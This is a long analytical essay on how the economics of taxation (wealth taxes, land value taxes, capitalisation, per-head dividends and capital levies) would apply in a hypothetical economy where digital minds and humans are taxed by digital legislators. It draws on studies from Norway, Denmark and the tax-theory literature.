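Norway's experience suggests that a wealth tax may drive away more rich people than the few implied by the Swedish result. In 2022 a new government there raised the wealth tax on the largest fortunes from 0.85 percent to 1.1 percent and increased the tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) compares households worth more than 100 million kroner (about 10 million dollars) with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax hardly changed. The share of the richer group leaving Norway in a year rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent. The Swedish estimates predict roughly that loss in the long run from a full percentage point of wealth tax, whereas Norway saw it within one year of a quarter-point increase, although the higher dividend tax presumably contributed.

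Blandhol's model implies that if people keep leaving at rates like these, wealth tax revenue will eventually fall by more than 80 percent. So far, revenue has risen despite the departures, reaching 0.6 percent of GDP according to BNN Bloomberg's *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025). The first year may also have been unusual, because Norway was tightening its rules for people who leave with untaxed gains. *Norway's Wealth Tax, Explained*, on the website Working with Norwegians, cites Finance Ministry estimates that emigrants took 134 billion kroner of such gains with them in 2022, but only 8 billion in 2023. If those figures are right, many rich Norwegians hurried to leave before the rules tightened, and a forecast that extends the 2022 response will overstate future departures.

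Frøseth (2026), in *Tax Migration as Social Contagion*, instead models departures as behaviour that can spread between people and reach a tipping point. If this is right, no single elasticity describes the response. A government could raise the tax several times with little effect and then lose a large part of its base at the next increase. Evidence from taxes of around 1 percent would be a poor guide to how humans would respond to the highest rates in the system.

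Much of this wealth can already move without its owner. The review by Kleven and colleagues describes research that matched leaked bank and law-firm records with Scandinavian tax data. The richest 0.01 percent owned about half of the offshore wealth in the leaks, and the researchers estimated that this group evaded about a quarter of the tax it owed. In a society of digital minds, an ordinary shareholder might hire a digital agent to read every country's tax laws and rearrange her holdings overnight. Her portfolio would then respond to taxes as fast as any digital mind, even if she never moved.

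### Digital minds need somewhere to run

Digital minds have to run on machines, which need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, and which are slow and expensive to move once installed. This weakens the premise's other assumption, that digital minds are hard to tax because they can move over a network.

Suppose two cities each have 100 machines, and each machine runs one digital mind and rents for 100 a year. The first city taxes each mind running there 20 a year. All 100 minds would like to leave, but every machine in the second city is in use. To keep their tenants, owners in the first city must lower the rent to 80. A mind there now pays 80 in rent and 20 in tax, the same total as in the second city, so it gains nothing by moving. The city collects 2,000 and still has 100 minds, and the machine owners bear the whole tax. In the short run, this tax looks much like the tax on land.

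The result holds only if there are no spare machines elsewhere and owners still find it worthwhile to pay for electricity at the lower rent. It also lasts only as long as the hardware. If owners replace a fifth of their machines every year and put all the new ones in the second city, the first city has 80 machines left after a year and 51 after three. Empty halls with power lines would slow this down, because the halls' owners would accept very low rents to fill them.

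When growth is faster, long-run effects appear sooner. Suppose computing capacity doubles every month, as the world's wealth does in the earlier illustration. If a city kept all its machines but attracted no new ones, its share of the world's computing would halve in a month and fall to about a four-thousandth of its original level in a year.

The same reasoning applies to the number of digital minds. If copies earn little more than they cost to run, a wage tax makes them unprofitable unless hardware gets cheaper. Hardware would get cheaper if the machines already existed and had no better use, so most copies would keep running. The number of copies would fall later, when investors built fewer machines. A digital population could therefore be a fairly inelastic tax base over one year but an extremely elastic one over ten.

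The size of the jurisdiction matters for both groups. Kleven and colleagues note that the elasticity of migration is enormous for a very small jurisdiction and falls to zero as the jurisdiction approaches the whole world economy. A digital mind can cross an ocean in a second, but moving saves it nothing if the tax applies on both sides, though it could still respond to the tax by running fewer copies of itself.

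The table compares the possible responses. "Measured" means that studies of real taxpayers support the entry, and "conjecture" means that it rests on reasoning.

| Response | Human person | Human-held land | Human-held financial wealth | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Measured: elasticity of 0.02 to 0.15 for people in or from the taxing country, 1 to 1.6 for foreigners | None, since land stays where it is | Measured in part: large sums offshore, but not how they react to tax rates | Conjecture: within seconds if machines elsewhere are free |
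| Changing numbers or amounts | Conjecture: fewer births, over decades | None for ordinary land | Measured: saving explains at most 6% of the Lucerne response | Conjecture: small until hardware wears out, then very large |
| Changing what is owned | Does not apply | Conjecture: sale to digital owners if only humans pay | Measured only as part of the total response of wealth | Conjecture: renting machines instead of owning them |
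| Changing legal form | Conjecture: uploading | Conjecture: a company holds the title | Holding companies are common in Norway, but their response to taxes is conjecture here | Conjecture: several copies register as one taxpayer |
| Concealing | Conjecture: difficult | Conjecture: very difficult | Measured: the richest 0.01% in Scandinavia evade about a quarter of their tax | Conjecture: easy for one mind on a small machine, hard for a city of them |

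The whole digital column is conjecture. Economists have estimated elasticities for humans, but nobody has estimated them for the digital group, so a confident claim that humans are less elastic isn't justified.

### Governments partly choose the elasticity

Swedish banks and brokers sent the tax office detailed reports on people's assets, while Swiss taxpayers report their own. This difference in rules is probably one reason the Swiss response is so large, and it could produce different responses even if people in the two countries were similar.

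Joel Slemrod and Wojciech Kopczuk developed a theory of this point in "The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income" (2002). In their model, the government chooses both the tax rate and another policy, such as how many returns to audit or how many kinds of income to tax. That policy costs money to run, but it can weaken taxpayers' responses to the tax. The government should therefore strengthen it until the added cost equals the added benefit, which includes reducing the waste those responses cause. The benefit grows with the tax rate, because hiding or rearranging income saves taxpayers more when the rate is high.

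Digital legislators would face this choice over their own kind. They could require every data centre to report which minds it runs, much as Swedish banks reported accounts. Suppose such a register costs 0.5 a year and lowers the digital elasticity in the two-base example from 2 to 0.5, while the human elasticity stays at the original 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Waste without the register | Waste with it | Saving, before the cost of 0.5 |
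|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bases, inverse-elasticity rates | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Equal bases, uniform rate | 1.16 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Humans own 1% and pay all they have, digital minds pay the rest | about 1.8 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |

The waste in the last row counts only the digital base, since the simple formula makes no sense for a tax that takes everything.

A legislature that already taxes humans at 20 percent and digital minds at 1 percent would gain almost nothing from the register, so it would not build one. Digital minds would stay hard to tax, and officials could keep citing their high elasticity as the reason for taxing humans. Under a uniform rate, the register pays for itself. While the two bases are equal in size and the human elasticity really is 0.1, unequal rates without a register still have the lowest total cost. But when humans own only 1 percent of everything, even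 a legislature that took everything humans own would need the register, because nearly all the revenue has to come from digital minds. Once the register exists, the rule recommends taxing humans at five times the digital rate instead of twenty, because the elasticities are then 0.1 and 0.5.

Governments can also make humans less elastic by taxing emigration. France, Spain and the United States are among the countries that tax some people who leave. In Blandhol's model, a tax of 1 percent on the market value of a firm when its owner emigrates keeps more of the productive owners in Norway. This changes the 2022 reform's effect on long-run output from a 1.3 percent loss to a slight gain. Legislators could also tax digital minds for leaving if they controlled the network connections, although it would be unclear whether a mind that sent out a copy and stayed behind had left.

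So measured elasticities describe how people respond to taxes under a particular set of rules. Digital legislators who said that efficiency forced them to tax humans would have to explain why they had not changed the rules for digital minds.

### How long the tax lasts

Humans can respond to a tax most quickly by changing their finances. A shareholder cannot change the tax due on last year's wealth, but she can rearrange her portfolio before the next one. Moving to another country takes months, and changes in population take decades. If a heavy tax on each person led every generation to have 10 percent fewer children than it otherwise would, the human population after three generations would be about 27 percent smaller than without the tax. A legislature of fast digital minds might not care about an effect so far in the future.

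Uploading could be much faster. A person who becomes an emulation leaves the biological tax base completely, so a tax on being biological acts as a subsidy for uploading. If she would pay 40 a year less in tax as a digital mind, and a brain scan costs 400, the scan pays for itself in ten years. Many people would still refuse because they would not regard the emulation as themselves. Others might have the scan, transfer their property to the copy and let it support them, if scanning leaves the body alive and the law allows the transfer.

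Bodily needs limit how much humans can pay in tax. Digital minds do not face this limit in the same way, since a mind that stops running for a year can start again. Suppose the woman with an income of 60 a year from shares holds 1,200 worth of them, returning 5 percent, and needs 20 a year for food and medicine. A fixed charge of 40 a year would leave her just enough, and she could pay it for life. A charge of 50 would force her to sell 10 worth of shares in the first year and a little more each year after that. She would pay in full for 39 years, during which the charge would seem to have no effect on the number of taxpayers, but her money would run out in the fortieth. If she or her heirs lived on the same shares for 50 years, the lower charge would raise more in total over that time.

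## Does an efficient land tax single out human owners?

Of everything humans own, land comes closest to a perfectly inelastic tax base. Henry George made the best-known case for taxing it in 1879, but the idea is older. Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, trace it back to Adam Smith and to the Physiocrats, a group of eighteenth-century French economists. They also quote Milton Friedman, who disliked most taxes, calling a tax on unimproved land the "least bad tax". The reason is the same as in the town with 100 plots, where the tax removed none of them. (Denmark and the Netherlands have reclaimed some land from the sea, so the supply is not completely fixed.)

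This reasoning applies whoever owns the land, because a plot stays where it is whether a human, a digital mind or a company holds the title. In the passage reproduced by Prosper Australia, Ramsey added that if several goods are in perfectly fixed supply, "it does not matter in what proportions" the government taxes them. Suppose humans own half of the town's plots and digital minds own the other half. A 30 percent tax on every plot raises as much as a 60 percent tax on the human half alone. As long as nobody sells, neither tax wastes anything, so a legislature that cares only about waste has no reason to prefer taxing only the humans.

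### When the best rate approaches 100 percent

Korinek and Lockwood work out how high the tax should be. In their model, firms produce output with capital, which people can add to, and with a fixed factor such as land. The government values everyone's welfare equally and pays its revenue back in equal amounts. Since a tax on land income changes nobody's behaviour, only its effect on who gets what limits the rate. The best outcome is equal consumption for everyone, and the government can get as close to this as it likes by raising both the tax on land income and a one-time tax on existing capital towards 100 percent. A very high consumption tax would have the same effect. A rate of 400 percent, for example, corresponds to an 80 percent tax on land income and on initial capital.

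If evasion or some other obstacle limits the consumption tax, the government should raise the land tax until owning land is no longer correlated with being better off. Suppose a human's only income is 100 a year from land, a digital mind owns no land, and the two share the tax revenue equally. If the digital mind has no income, the best rate is 100 percent, which leaves each of them with 50. If it earns 60, the best rate is 40 percent. The human then keeps 60 of her rent and each receives 20 in revenue, so both end up with 80. If the digital mind earns 100, the government should not tax land at all.

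A high tax rate on land causes little economic distortion because the supply is fixed, but in this model inequality makes a high rate desirable. Legislators who wanted only revenue would have no reason to stop at 40 percent or to spare digital landowners.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which an AI entity owns all the capital and its welfare does not count. They again conclude that the government could tax rents at close to 100 percent, but here the AI pays and humans receive the money. The efficiency argument is the same in both cases, so legislators cannot use it to decide which group should pay the other.

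### Who loses on announcement day

A land tax treats all owners alike, but its burden on each owner depends on when they bought the land. This is because of capitalisation, the fall in an asset's price that reflects the future taxes buyers expect to pay on it.

If investors can earn 5 percent elsewhere, a plot that yields 10,000 a year in ground rent sells for 200,000, because 5 percent of 200,000 is 10,000. If the government then announces a permanent 60 percent tax on ground rent, the owner keeps 4,000 a year and the price drops to 80,000. She loses 120,000 on the day of the announcement, whether or not she ever sells.

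| Yearly cost of holding the plot | Bought before any tax was expected, if none comes | Bought after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Interest forgone on the purchase price | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Tax | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A digital mind that buys the plot a year later pays 6,000 a year in tax, but it bears no loss because it paid 120,000 less for the land.

Most real land taxes are a percentage of the land's price instead of its rent. If *R* is the yearly rent, *i* the interest rate and *t* the tax rate on the price, the price settles at

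*R* / (*i* + *t*).

To take 60 percent of the rent in the example, *t* has to be 7.5 percent. The price is then 10,000 / 0.125, or 80,000, and 7.5 percent of that is 6,000. To take the 85 percent that many Georgists would accept, *t* has to be about 28 percent, and the price falls to 30,000. As the share taken approaches 100 percent, the price approaches zero, and assessors have less and less to measure.

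A 60 percent tax on all 100 plots, each yielding 10,000, would reduce land value by 12 million. If humans own 80 of the plots when the tax is announced, they lose 9.6 million and digital owners lose 2.4 million. If humans have already sold 70 of their 80 plots at the old price, they lose only 1.2 million. Each group's loss depends on the value of the land it owns, not the area. In Hanson's scenario, humans keep most of the Earth's surface, but the most valuable sites are presumably in or near the dense cities where ems live.

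Selling early helps only if buyers do not expect the tax. If buyers think it has an even chance of passing and pay 140,000, a human who sells at that price has already lost 60,000. The digital buyer then loses the other 60,000 if the tax passes and gains 60,000 if it fails. Each change in expectations therefore affects whoever owns the land at the time.

How much this matters to human owners depends on how much of their wealth is in land. Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues estimate in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus* that land makes up more than half of nonfinancial assets in the United States, and between 40 and 60 percent in almost all the other industrialised countries they checked. Nonfinancial assets include buildings and machines but not shares and bonds, so land can be a much smaller share of a household's total wealth. A human with a 200,000 plot and 300,000 in shares would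 lose 24 percent of her wealth to the 60 percent tax, or somewhat more if the companies she invests in own land. These proportions may also change a lot once digital minds compete for sites and capital grows much faster than it does now.

### What happened to Danish house prices

Denmark has taxed land values since 1926. In 2007 a reform cut the number of municipalities from 270 to 98, and those that merged had to adopt a single land tax rate. Some owners' taxes rose and others' fell, for reasons that had little to do with local house prices. Høj, Jørgensen and Schou (2018), in *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation*, used these changes to test the theory and concluded that prices had adjusted by the full value of the future taxes.

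Their working paper, *Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (2017), covers about 211,000 sales of single-family homes between 2001 and 2008. It estimates that in 2007 an extra yearly tax of 0.1 percent of a home's value lowered its price by about 4.3 percent. On a house worth 1.5 million kroner, an extra 1,500 kroner in tax each year took about 64,000 off the price. Since 1,500 is 2.3 percent of 64,000, buyers behaved as if they discounted future taxes at 2.3 percent a year. Høj and colleagues consider 2 to 3 percent reasonable, given the real interest rates that Danish households faced. The effect for 2008 was much smaller and implied a discount rate of 4.1 percent, but they set that year aside because of the financial crisis and a large revision of land assessments.

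Nielsson and colleagues studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They compared repeated sales of the same homes, up to 2019, in neighbouring municipalities that had merged. They predicted each area's tax change from its 1995 tax rate and population, so that local conditions just before the reform would not influence the result. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out full capitalisation at any discount rate below 8 percent. With a method closer to that of Høj and colleagues, they found a similar price effect, but it disappeared once they dropped vacation homes and controlled for how common such homes were in each area. Prices in areas with many vacation homes happened to diverge from prices elsewhere at about the time of the reform.

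This objection is serious because it gives a specific reason the earlier result could be wrong. If Nielsson and colleagues are right, people who owned land at the time of the announcement bore only part of the tax, and tenants and later buyers bore the rest. They suggest that rent control may explain this. Danish law holds many rents below market level but lets landlords pass tax increases on to tenants, so a landlord's income, and therefore the property's price, may not fall. However, they have no direct evidence on rents, and they also find no price effect for single-family homes, where most owners live in the house and have no tenant to charge.

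The Danish tax changes were also small. Where the rate rose, it rose by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 7.5 in the example above. A family choosing a house may overlook a few thousand kroner a year, but a digital investor would be very unlikely to overlook a tax that takes 60 percent of a plot's rent. Full capitalisation therefore seems the better assumption for a large tax, although the Danish data are not conclusive. If buyers did ignore part of the tax, human owners would lose less than 120,000, and the digital minds who bought from them would lose the difference.

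The evidence on waste is more favourable to the theory. Nielsson and colleagues found that higher land taxes had no effect on how much housing people built or how many empty plots they developed. Existing owners were no more likely to sell. But areas where the tax rose ended up with fewer older homeowners, apparently because older people avoided moving there. If Hanson's retiree-like humans did the same, even a neutral land tax could gradually shift them away from high-tax areas. Denmark also offers retired people subsidised loans to pay the tax, which would help someone like the woman whose land tax exceeds her cash income.

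### A tax on human-held plots only

If digital legislators charged the 60 percent tax only on plots with human owners, humans would sell to digital minds, as in the earlier example of such a tax. A human owner need not lose money by selling. Under the tax, the plot is worth 80,000 to her and 200,000 to a digital mind, and if several digital minds bid for it, the price stays near 200,000. She can invest the proceeds at 5 percent and earn about 10,000 a year, which covers the rent on the plot if she wants to stay.

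The buyer does not need cash. The seller can lend him the 200,000, so that he owes her 10,000 a year in interest and she owes him 10,000 in rent. If the paperwork costs 5,000, both sides still gain from the sale, but the tax has wasted 5,000 and raised no revenue. Although the supply of plots is fixed, the supply of human-held plots is extremely elastic.

The sale might go less smoothly if humans still held most of the wealth. Digital buyers might be too few, or have too little credit, to buy all the human-owned land at once. If the price fell to 150,000, each human seller would lose 50,000. That money would go to the buyer, so legislators who owned land funds might like the result, but it would not raise government revenue.

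Existing land taxes cause a similar problem when they treat plots differently. Skak (2014), in *Forvridningseffekter af jordbeskatning*, argues that Denmark keeps too much land in farming and makes its cities too dense by taxing farmland at lower rates than urban land. Although the total amount of land is fixed, owners can change how they use it, so only a tax that is the same for every use and every owner avoids waste.

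Legislators could try to stop the sales by charging 120,000 whenever a human sold a plot to someone exempt from the tax. A human who sold for 200,000 would then keep 80,000, the same as the plot is worth if she holds on to it. The charge would also have to apply when she gave the plot to a digital friend or moved it into a company. Even so, it would work only once per plot. After a plot had passed to a digital owner, no human would buy it back, because she could bid at most 80,000 against 200,000. In effect, the government would be taking 120,000 from everyone who was human and owned a plot on announcement day. (One-time levies on wealth in general raise a further problem, which is whether people will go on saving afterwards.)

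The other option is to tax occupation, so that a human living on the plot pays 6,000 a year even if a digital mind owns it. The landlord can get 10,000 from a digital tenant and will not accept less from a human. The human would have to pay 16,000 in total, so she would move somewhere smaller or cheaper. On land that rents for 100 a year, a 60 percent charge raises only 60. To raise much money from people who can keep moving to cheaper land, legislators would have to charge every human the same amount regardless of the size or location of the land they live on, which is a poll tax.

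### Can the burden move off land?

The capitalisation example assumes that the tax does not change the interest rate or the ground rent. Feldstein (1977), in *The Surprising Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent*, argued that it would change both. People save for retirement by holding both land and productive capital such as machines. If a tax makes land worth less, they need more capital to retire on. The extra capital lowers the interest rate, and it raises wages and ground rents because there are more machines for each worker and each plot. Landowners then pass part of the tax on to owners of capital, who earn less.

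Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rent rises from 10,000 to 11,000 and the interest rate falls from 5 to 4 percent. The owner keeps 4,400 a year after tax, and the plot is worth 110,000 instead of 80,000, so the owner loses 90,000 instead of 120,000. Feldstein showed that the price of land could end up higher than before the tax. In this example, that would require an interest rate below 2.2 percent, and extra saving alone would probably not lower it that far.

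Humans who live on their savings would not necessarily benefit from this. They would lose less on their land, but new investments would earn 4 percent instead of 5. The gain in wages would go mainly to digital minds, since they do the work.

Calvo, Kotlikoff and Rodriguez (1979), in *The Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent*, replied that the traditional result still holds if people care about their descendants and leave them bequests. Such a family adds to its capital until the return equals the rate at which it discounts its descendants' consumption. A land tax does not change that rate, so in the long run it leaves the amount of capital and the interest rate unchanged, and the landowner bears the whole tax. This result applies when the government compensates people for the tax.

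The economist George Fane offered another reply in 1984, which a Georgist wiki entry on the debate, *Feldstein, "The Surprising Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent"*, describes using later papers. Like Feldstein, Fane modelled people who save only for themselves, but he assumed that the government fully compensates landowners with perpetual bonds. In the plot example, the owner would receive bonds worth 120,000, which at 5 percent pay her 6,000 a year forever. She loses no wealth, so she has no reason to build up extra capital, and the price of land falls by the full 120,000. The tax therefore creates no burden to shift, but the interest on the bonds uses up all the revenue, leaving the government none to spend.

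The right assumption for a society of digital minds depends on who does the saving. A digital mind need not age or retire, so it has no obvious reason to save for old age. Petrucci (2004), in *On the Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent with Infinite Horizons*, models people who live for ever and finds that with a competitive labour market and lump-sum compensation, the tax stays on land. If digital minds that live for ever did most of the saving, land prices would probably respond much as in the simple example. If humans still held nearly all wealth and saved mainly for their own needs, Feldstein's effect could be larger. But humans in Hanson's scenario have no wages, so they could rebuild their savings only by spending less.

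### Paying the revenue back per head

Georgists often propose returning the revenue as an equal payment to everyone, as in Altman's plan. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that people can accumulate capital without limit but that everyone has exactly one brain. This makes payments per head hard to exploit today, but a digital mind can multiply its "heads" by running as many copies of itself as it can pay for.

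Suppose 100 humans and 900 digital minds live in the town. The 60 percent tax on 100 plots raises 600,000 a year, so each resident gets a dividend of 600. A human with one plot pays 6,000 and gets 600 back, while a human without land gains 600. But if running a copy of a digital mind costs 100 a year, it is profitable to create copies that do nothing except collect the dividend. If the rent, the cost of hardware and the number of humans stay the same, copying continues until there are 6,000 residents and the dividend has fallen to 100. The humans together then receive 10,000 a year instead of 60,000.

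The land tax still causes no waste, but the town spends 500,000 a year running 5,000 extra copies. Unless legislators value those copies' lives for their own sake, the dividend has wasted five sixths of the revenue. The problem gets worse if the extra copies can work. A copy that earns 95 a year needs only 5 from the dividend to break even, so the dividend would fall to 5 and the population would rise to 120,000, or somewhat fewer if so many new workers pushed down wages.

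Korinek and Lockwood's result that the land tax should approach 100 percent relies on the same kind of payment. Their model has a fixed population, so nobody can collect more by multiplying. If the population could vary, distributing the proceeds would create waste, even though the land tax itself would not.

The town could instead give the government no share and refund the tax to owners according to what each owned on announcement day. In Nielsson and colleagues' model, this changes only the price of land. It protects human owners completely and removes the incentive to copy, but it defeats the tax's purpose of raising revenue.

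Another option is to issue 1,000 shares of the dividend, one for each existing resident, and make copies divide the share of the mind they came from. If a mind made one copy, each of the two would receive 300, so copying would bring in no extra money. Humans could live under a similar rule fairly easily, because if a couple left their shares to two children, each child would eventually have a full one. But if a digital mind had a thousand copies, each would get 0.6, while a human would still get 600. If every copy had a vote, most voters would gain by replacing the shares with equal payments per head, even though that would bring back the incentive to copy.

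## Can human wealth be taxed once without discouraging later saving?

A new land tax falls mostly on whoever owns the land when the tax is announced, because those owners cannot undo their purchase. A capital levy, a one-time tax on existing wealth, does the same to owners of every kind of asset. Suppose a woman put 100 into shares twenty years ago, and they have grown at 5 percent a year to about 265. If the government takes 30 percent tonight without warning, it collects about 80. She saved expecting no levy, and she cannot change those decisions now. An unforeseen levy is therefore close to a lump-sum tax.

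If she had known about the levy from the start, she would have expected her 100 to grow to 186 after tax, a return of about 3.1 percent a year instead of 5. That is equivalent to a 37 percent tax on her return every year, and she might have saved less. The effect is much worse for money saved shortly before the levy. Someone who invests 100 a year before it gets back only 73.50, and needs more than seven years of growth in total to recover the original 100. As the date approaches, people have a strong reason to spend their money or move it where it can't be taxed.

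A surprise levy discourages later saving unless people believe that it will not happen again. If they see a 10 percent chance each year of another 30 percent levy, the expected return on new savings falls from 5 percent to about 1.9 percent. If they see a 2 percent chance, it falls to about 4.4 percent.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why governments struggle to make such promises credible. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not protect houses there. Once houses are built, however, protecting them is the best policy, and people who foresee this build anyway. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the policy that was best when the government promised it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In 1980 Stanley Fischer applied the idea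 to taxes on capital and showed that even a government that wants the best for its citizens has a reason to mislead them about future taxes.

Suppose a government needs 15 and can get it from wages, at a deadweight loss of 3, or from savings. People save 100 if they expect no levy and 50 if they expect one of 30 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

| | People save | Levy | Revenue | Deadweight loss |
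|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government promises no levy and taxes wages | 100 | None | 15 | 3 |
| Government breaks the promise by surprise | 100 | 15% | 15 | 0 |
| People expect the levy | 50 | 30% | 15 | 7.5 |

Once people have saved 100, a levy on those savings causes less waste than a wage tax, so a government that minimises waste breaks its promise not to impose one. People who expect this save only 50. The government still prefers the levy, because the damage to saving has already happened and a wage tax would add a loss of 3. The total loss is 7.5, compared with 3 if the government had been unable to break its promise.

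The third premise in the case against humans has the same problem. A legislature known to care only about avoiding waste cannot credibly promise to leave savings alone, because each year's existing wealth is the least wasteful thing to tax that year. The one-time levy looks efficient only if the legislature ignores the effect on its own reputation.

### Zero in the long run, but heavy at the start

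Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 concluded that a government able to commit to a tax plan for all future years should eventually reduce its tax on capital to zero. Many economists took this as a strong argument against taxing capital at all. A common explanation is that the effect of taxing the return to saving compounds over time. If the government takes 30 percent of a 5 percent return, savers keep 3.5 percent. To have a given sum in ten years, they must put aside 15 percent more than they would without the tax. They must put aside about twice as much to have that sum in fifty years, and more than four times as much to have it in a hundred.

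However, the zero rate applies only in the long run. The models start with existing capital, and the most efficient plan would take much of it immediately. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, explain that economists cap the tax rate to prevent this. Some later studies impose the cap only in the first period. With commonly assumed preferences, the best plan then stops taxing capital after the second period. For human owners, that would mean a very heavy tax early on, followed by a promise never to tax their capital again.

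Straub and Werning also showed that even Chamley's and Judd's own models do not imply a zero long-run tax on capital. In Judd's model, capitalists own all the capital and do no work, while workers save nothing. This resembles a society where humans live on income from shares and digital minds do the work, except that digital minds may save too. Straub and Werning mostly study a government that gives no weight to capitalists' welfare and taxes them to pay workers.

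The answer depends on how readily people move their spending from one year to another when the return on saving changes. Economists call this the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, people who expect lower returns save more to protect their later spending. In the extreme case, a woman needs exactly 265 in twenty years for medical treatment. She has to save 100 today if she expects no levy, and about 143 if she expects a 30 percent levy.

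A government can exploit this by announcing taxes that rise over time. Capitalists save more in the early years, which raises wages and revenue, and the capital stock shrinks only much later. Straub and Werning prove that the best plan then ends with a high tax on capital. If the government has no spending of its own, the tax approaches 100 percent of wealth. In one numerical example with government spending, the yearly tax reaches about 85 percent of wealth, including that year's return, after roughly two centuries. Capital is by then so scarce that it earns an enormous return. If the elasticity is above 1, the tax eventually falls to zero, but it may take centuries to drop below 1 percent of wealth a year. Straub and Werning say that economists widely consider values below 1 more plausible.

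The fear of future taxes does not always reduce saving at first. It can also reverse the usual problem of broken promises, because a government whose plan relies on the threat of higher taxes later may want to lower them when it reconsiders the plan. But in Judd's model, a permanent tax still reduces capital in the long run, whatever the elasticity.

In Chamley's model, everyone is alike and the government can borrow. Straub and Werning found that the tax on capital can stay at its cap forever if the elasticity is below 1 and public debt is high enough, even though the government could balance its budget without this. For another class of preferences, the tax reaches zero only when people have no private wealth left or the government no longer needs to tax wages. In the first case, the zero rate would come too late to help human owners.

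Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, traces both the zero rate and the very high one to an oddity in the mathematics of infinity, and doubts that either result matters much for policy. That is a good reason not to rely on either for a society where the human share of wealth could collapse within a year. Neither result shows that legislators should spare wealth that already exists.

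### A levy inside a consumption tax

Legislators could also tax existing wealth without passing a levy. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at a rate *c* is equivalent to a tax of

*c* / (1 + *c*)

on wages, combined with a one-time tax at the same rate on the wealth people already own. A consumption tax of 43 percent therefore works like a 30 percent tax on both.

Suppose a human has no wages and owns shares worth 1,200. After the government introduces the 43 percent tax, her shares buy goods worth 840 before tax, which is what a 30 percent levy would have left her. If she waits twenty years, her shares grow to about 3,180 and buy goods worth about 2,230, again 70 percent of their value. Since she loses the same fraction whenever she spends, the tax does not reduce her reward for waiting.

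Digital minds would pay the consumption tax on whatever they bought for themselves. But if Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for computing used in production covered the hardware that working digital minds run on, a mind that earned little more than its running costs would pay almost no tax. The tax could then fall mainly on humans, even with no mention of them or their wealth in the law.

Korinek and Lockwood set aside an explicit tax on initial capital because it is time-inconsistent and could be seen as expropriation. They use a consumption tax instead, but acknowledge that an unexpected increase in it is an implicit levy on existing wealth. If people foresee the increase, they have a reason to spend before it comes, just as they would before an open levy. Savers who understand this equivalence would therefore worry about the next increase too. The main practical difference is that a consumption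 tax collects money slowly, as people spend, so human owners have time to move somewhere with a lower rate.

### What happened when governments tried it

Governments have mostly considered capital levies as a way to pay off large debts, especially after wars. Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argues that a levy need not discourage later saving if governments impose it only after events that everyone can verify and that are outside any government's control. People would then know that the next levy would come only after another such event.

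In practice, few levies have worked. Eichengreen explains that property owners resist them and that in a democracy their objections cause delay. Meanwhile, owners move their wealth abroad, and the emergency that justified the levy recedes into the past. He finds success only in cases like Japan after the Second World War, where important parts of the democratic process were suspended. Because an outside power imposed the levy, people had less reason to distrust later Japanese governments.

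Michael Keen (2013), writing on the International Monetary Fund's blog, agrees that levies have rarely raised much money and thinks that a surprise levy damages confidence in the whole tax system. Investors might wonder, for example, whether the government will suddenly stop letting them deduct interest on old loans. He therefore expects any actual capital levy to be very distorting. This history warrants some caution because, as O'Donovan (2021) notes in *One-off wealth taxes*, many surveys of such levies date from the mid-twentieth century.

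Digital legislators might avoid the delay. If they think a thousand times faster than humans, they can fit a two-year debate into about eighteen hours. Human owners would also be a minority of voters, so they could not block the bill. But a shareholder with a fast digital agent could move her assets within those eighteen hours, unless the law applied to what she owned before the debate began.

Later Japanese governments kept their reputation because an outside power took the blame for the levy. That protection would be harder to reproduce. No outside power would take the blame, and digital savers would have to trust the same legislature that had just imposed the levy. Legislators could argue that they were responding to an event that can happen only once, the loss of human work's value. That would satisfy Eichengreen's condition only if digital savers believed that nothing similar could happen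 to them.

### Whose saving matters?

The usual warning about capital levies assumes that the economy needs the future saving of the people who pay. For humans, this becomes less true over time. In the earlier illustration, where their share of all wealth falls from 90 to 1.4 percent in a year, their share of new saving falls from about 45 percent to about 0.7 percent. A levy in the first month would raise a great deal of revenue but could seriously reduce investment. By the end of the year, legislators could ignore the effect on human saving, but a 30 percent levy would raise only about 0.4 percent of total wealth.

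The government might not lose the growth of the assets it took. Korinek and Lockwood describe the taxation of AI-owned capital as a harvesting problem, because whatever people take today can no longer grow. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which humans discount the future, often estimated at about 4 percent. But shares keep growing when their owner changes. If digital legislators moved human-owned shares into a public fund, the fund would earn the same 5 percent, so they would have no reason to leave the shares with humans in order to collect more later.

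Once human saving is negligible, humans are protected mainly because digital savers who see them taxed may expect to be taxed later themselves. This protection requires digital savers to exist. If most digital voters earn just enough to keep running, as they might under Hanson's assumptions, they own nothing that a later legislature could take. They would still benefit from investment, because new hardware lowers their running costs, but they would have less personal reason to fear a later tax than wealthy digital minds.

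### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems with property would protect human property out of self-interest. He compares this to the wealth of Alaska, roughly a trillion dollars, which the other 49 American states could confiscate by amending the constitution or by winning an easy war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would worry about being next, and people would stop working and investing. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. In the AXRP interview, he says that industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse.

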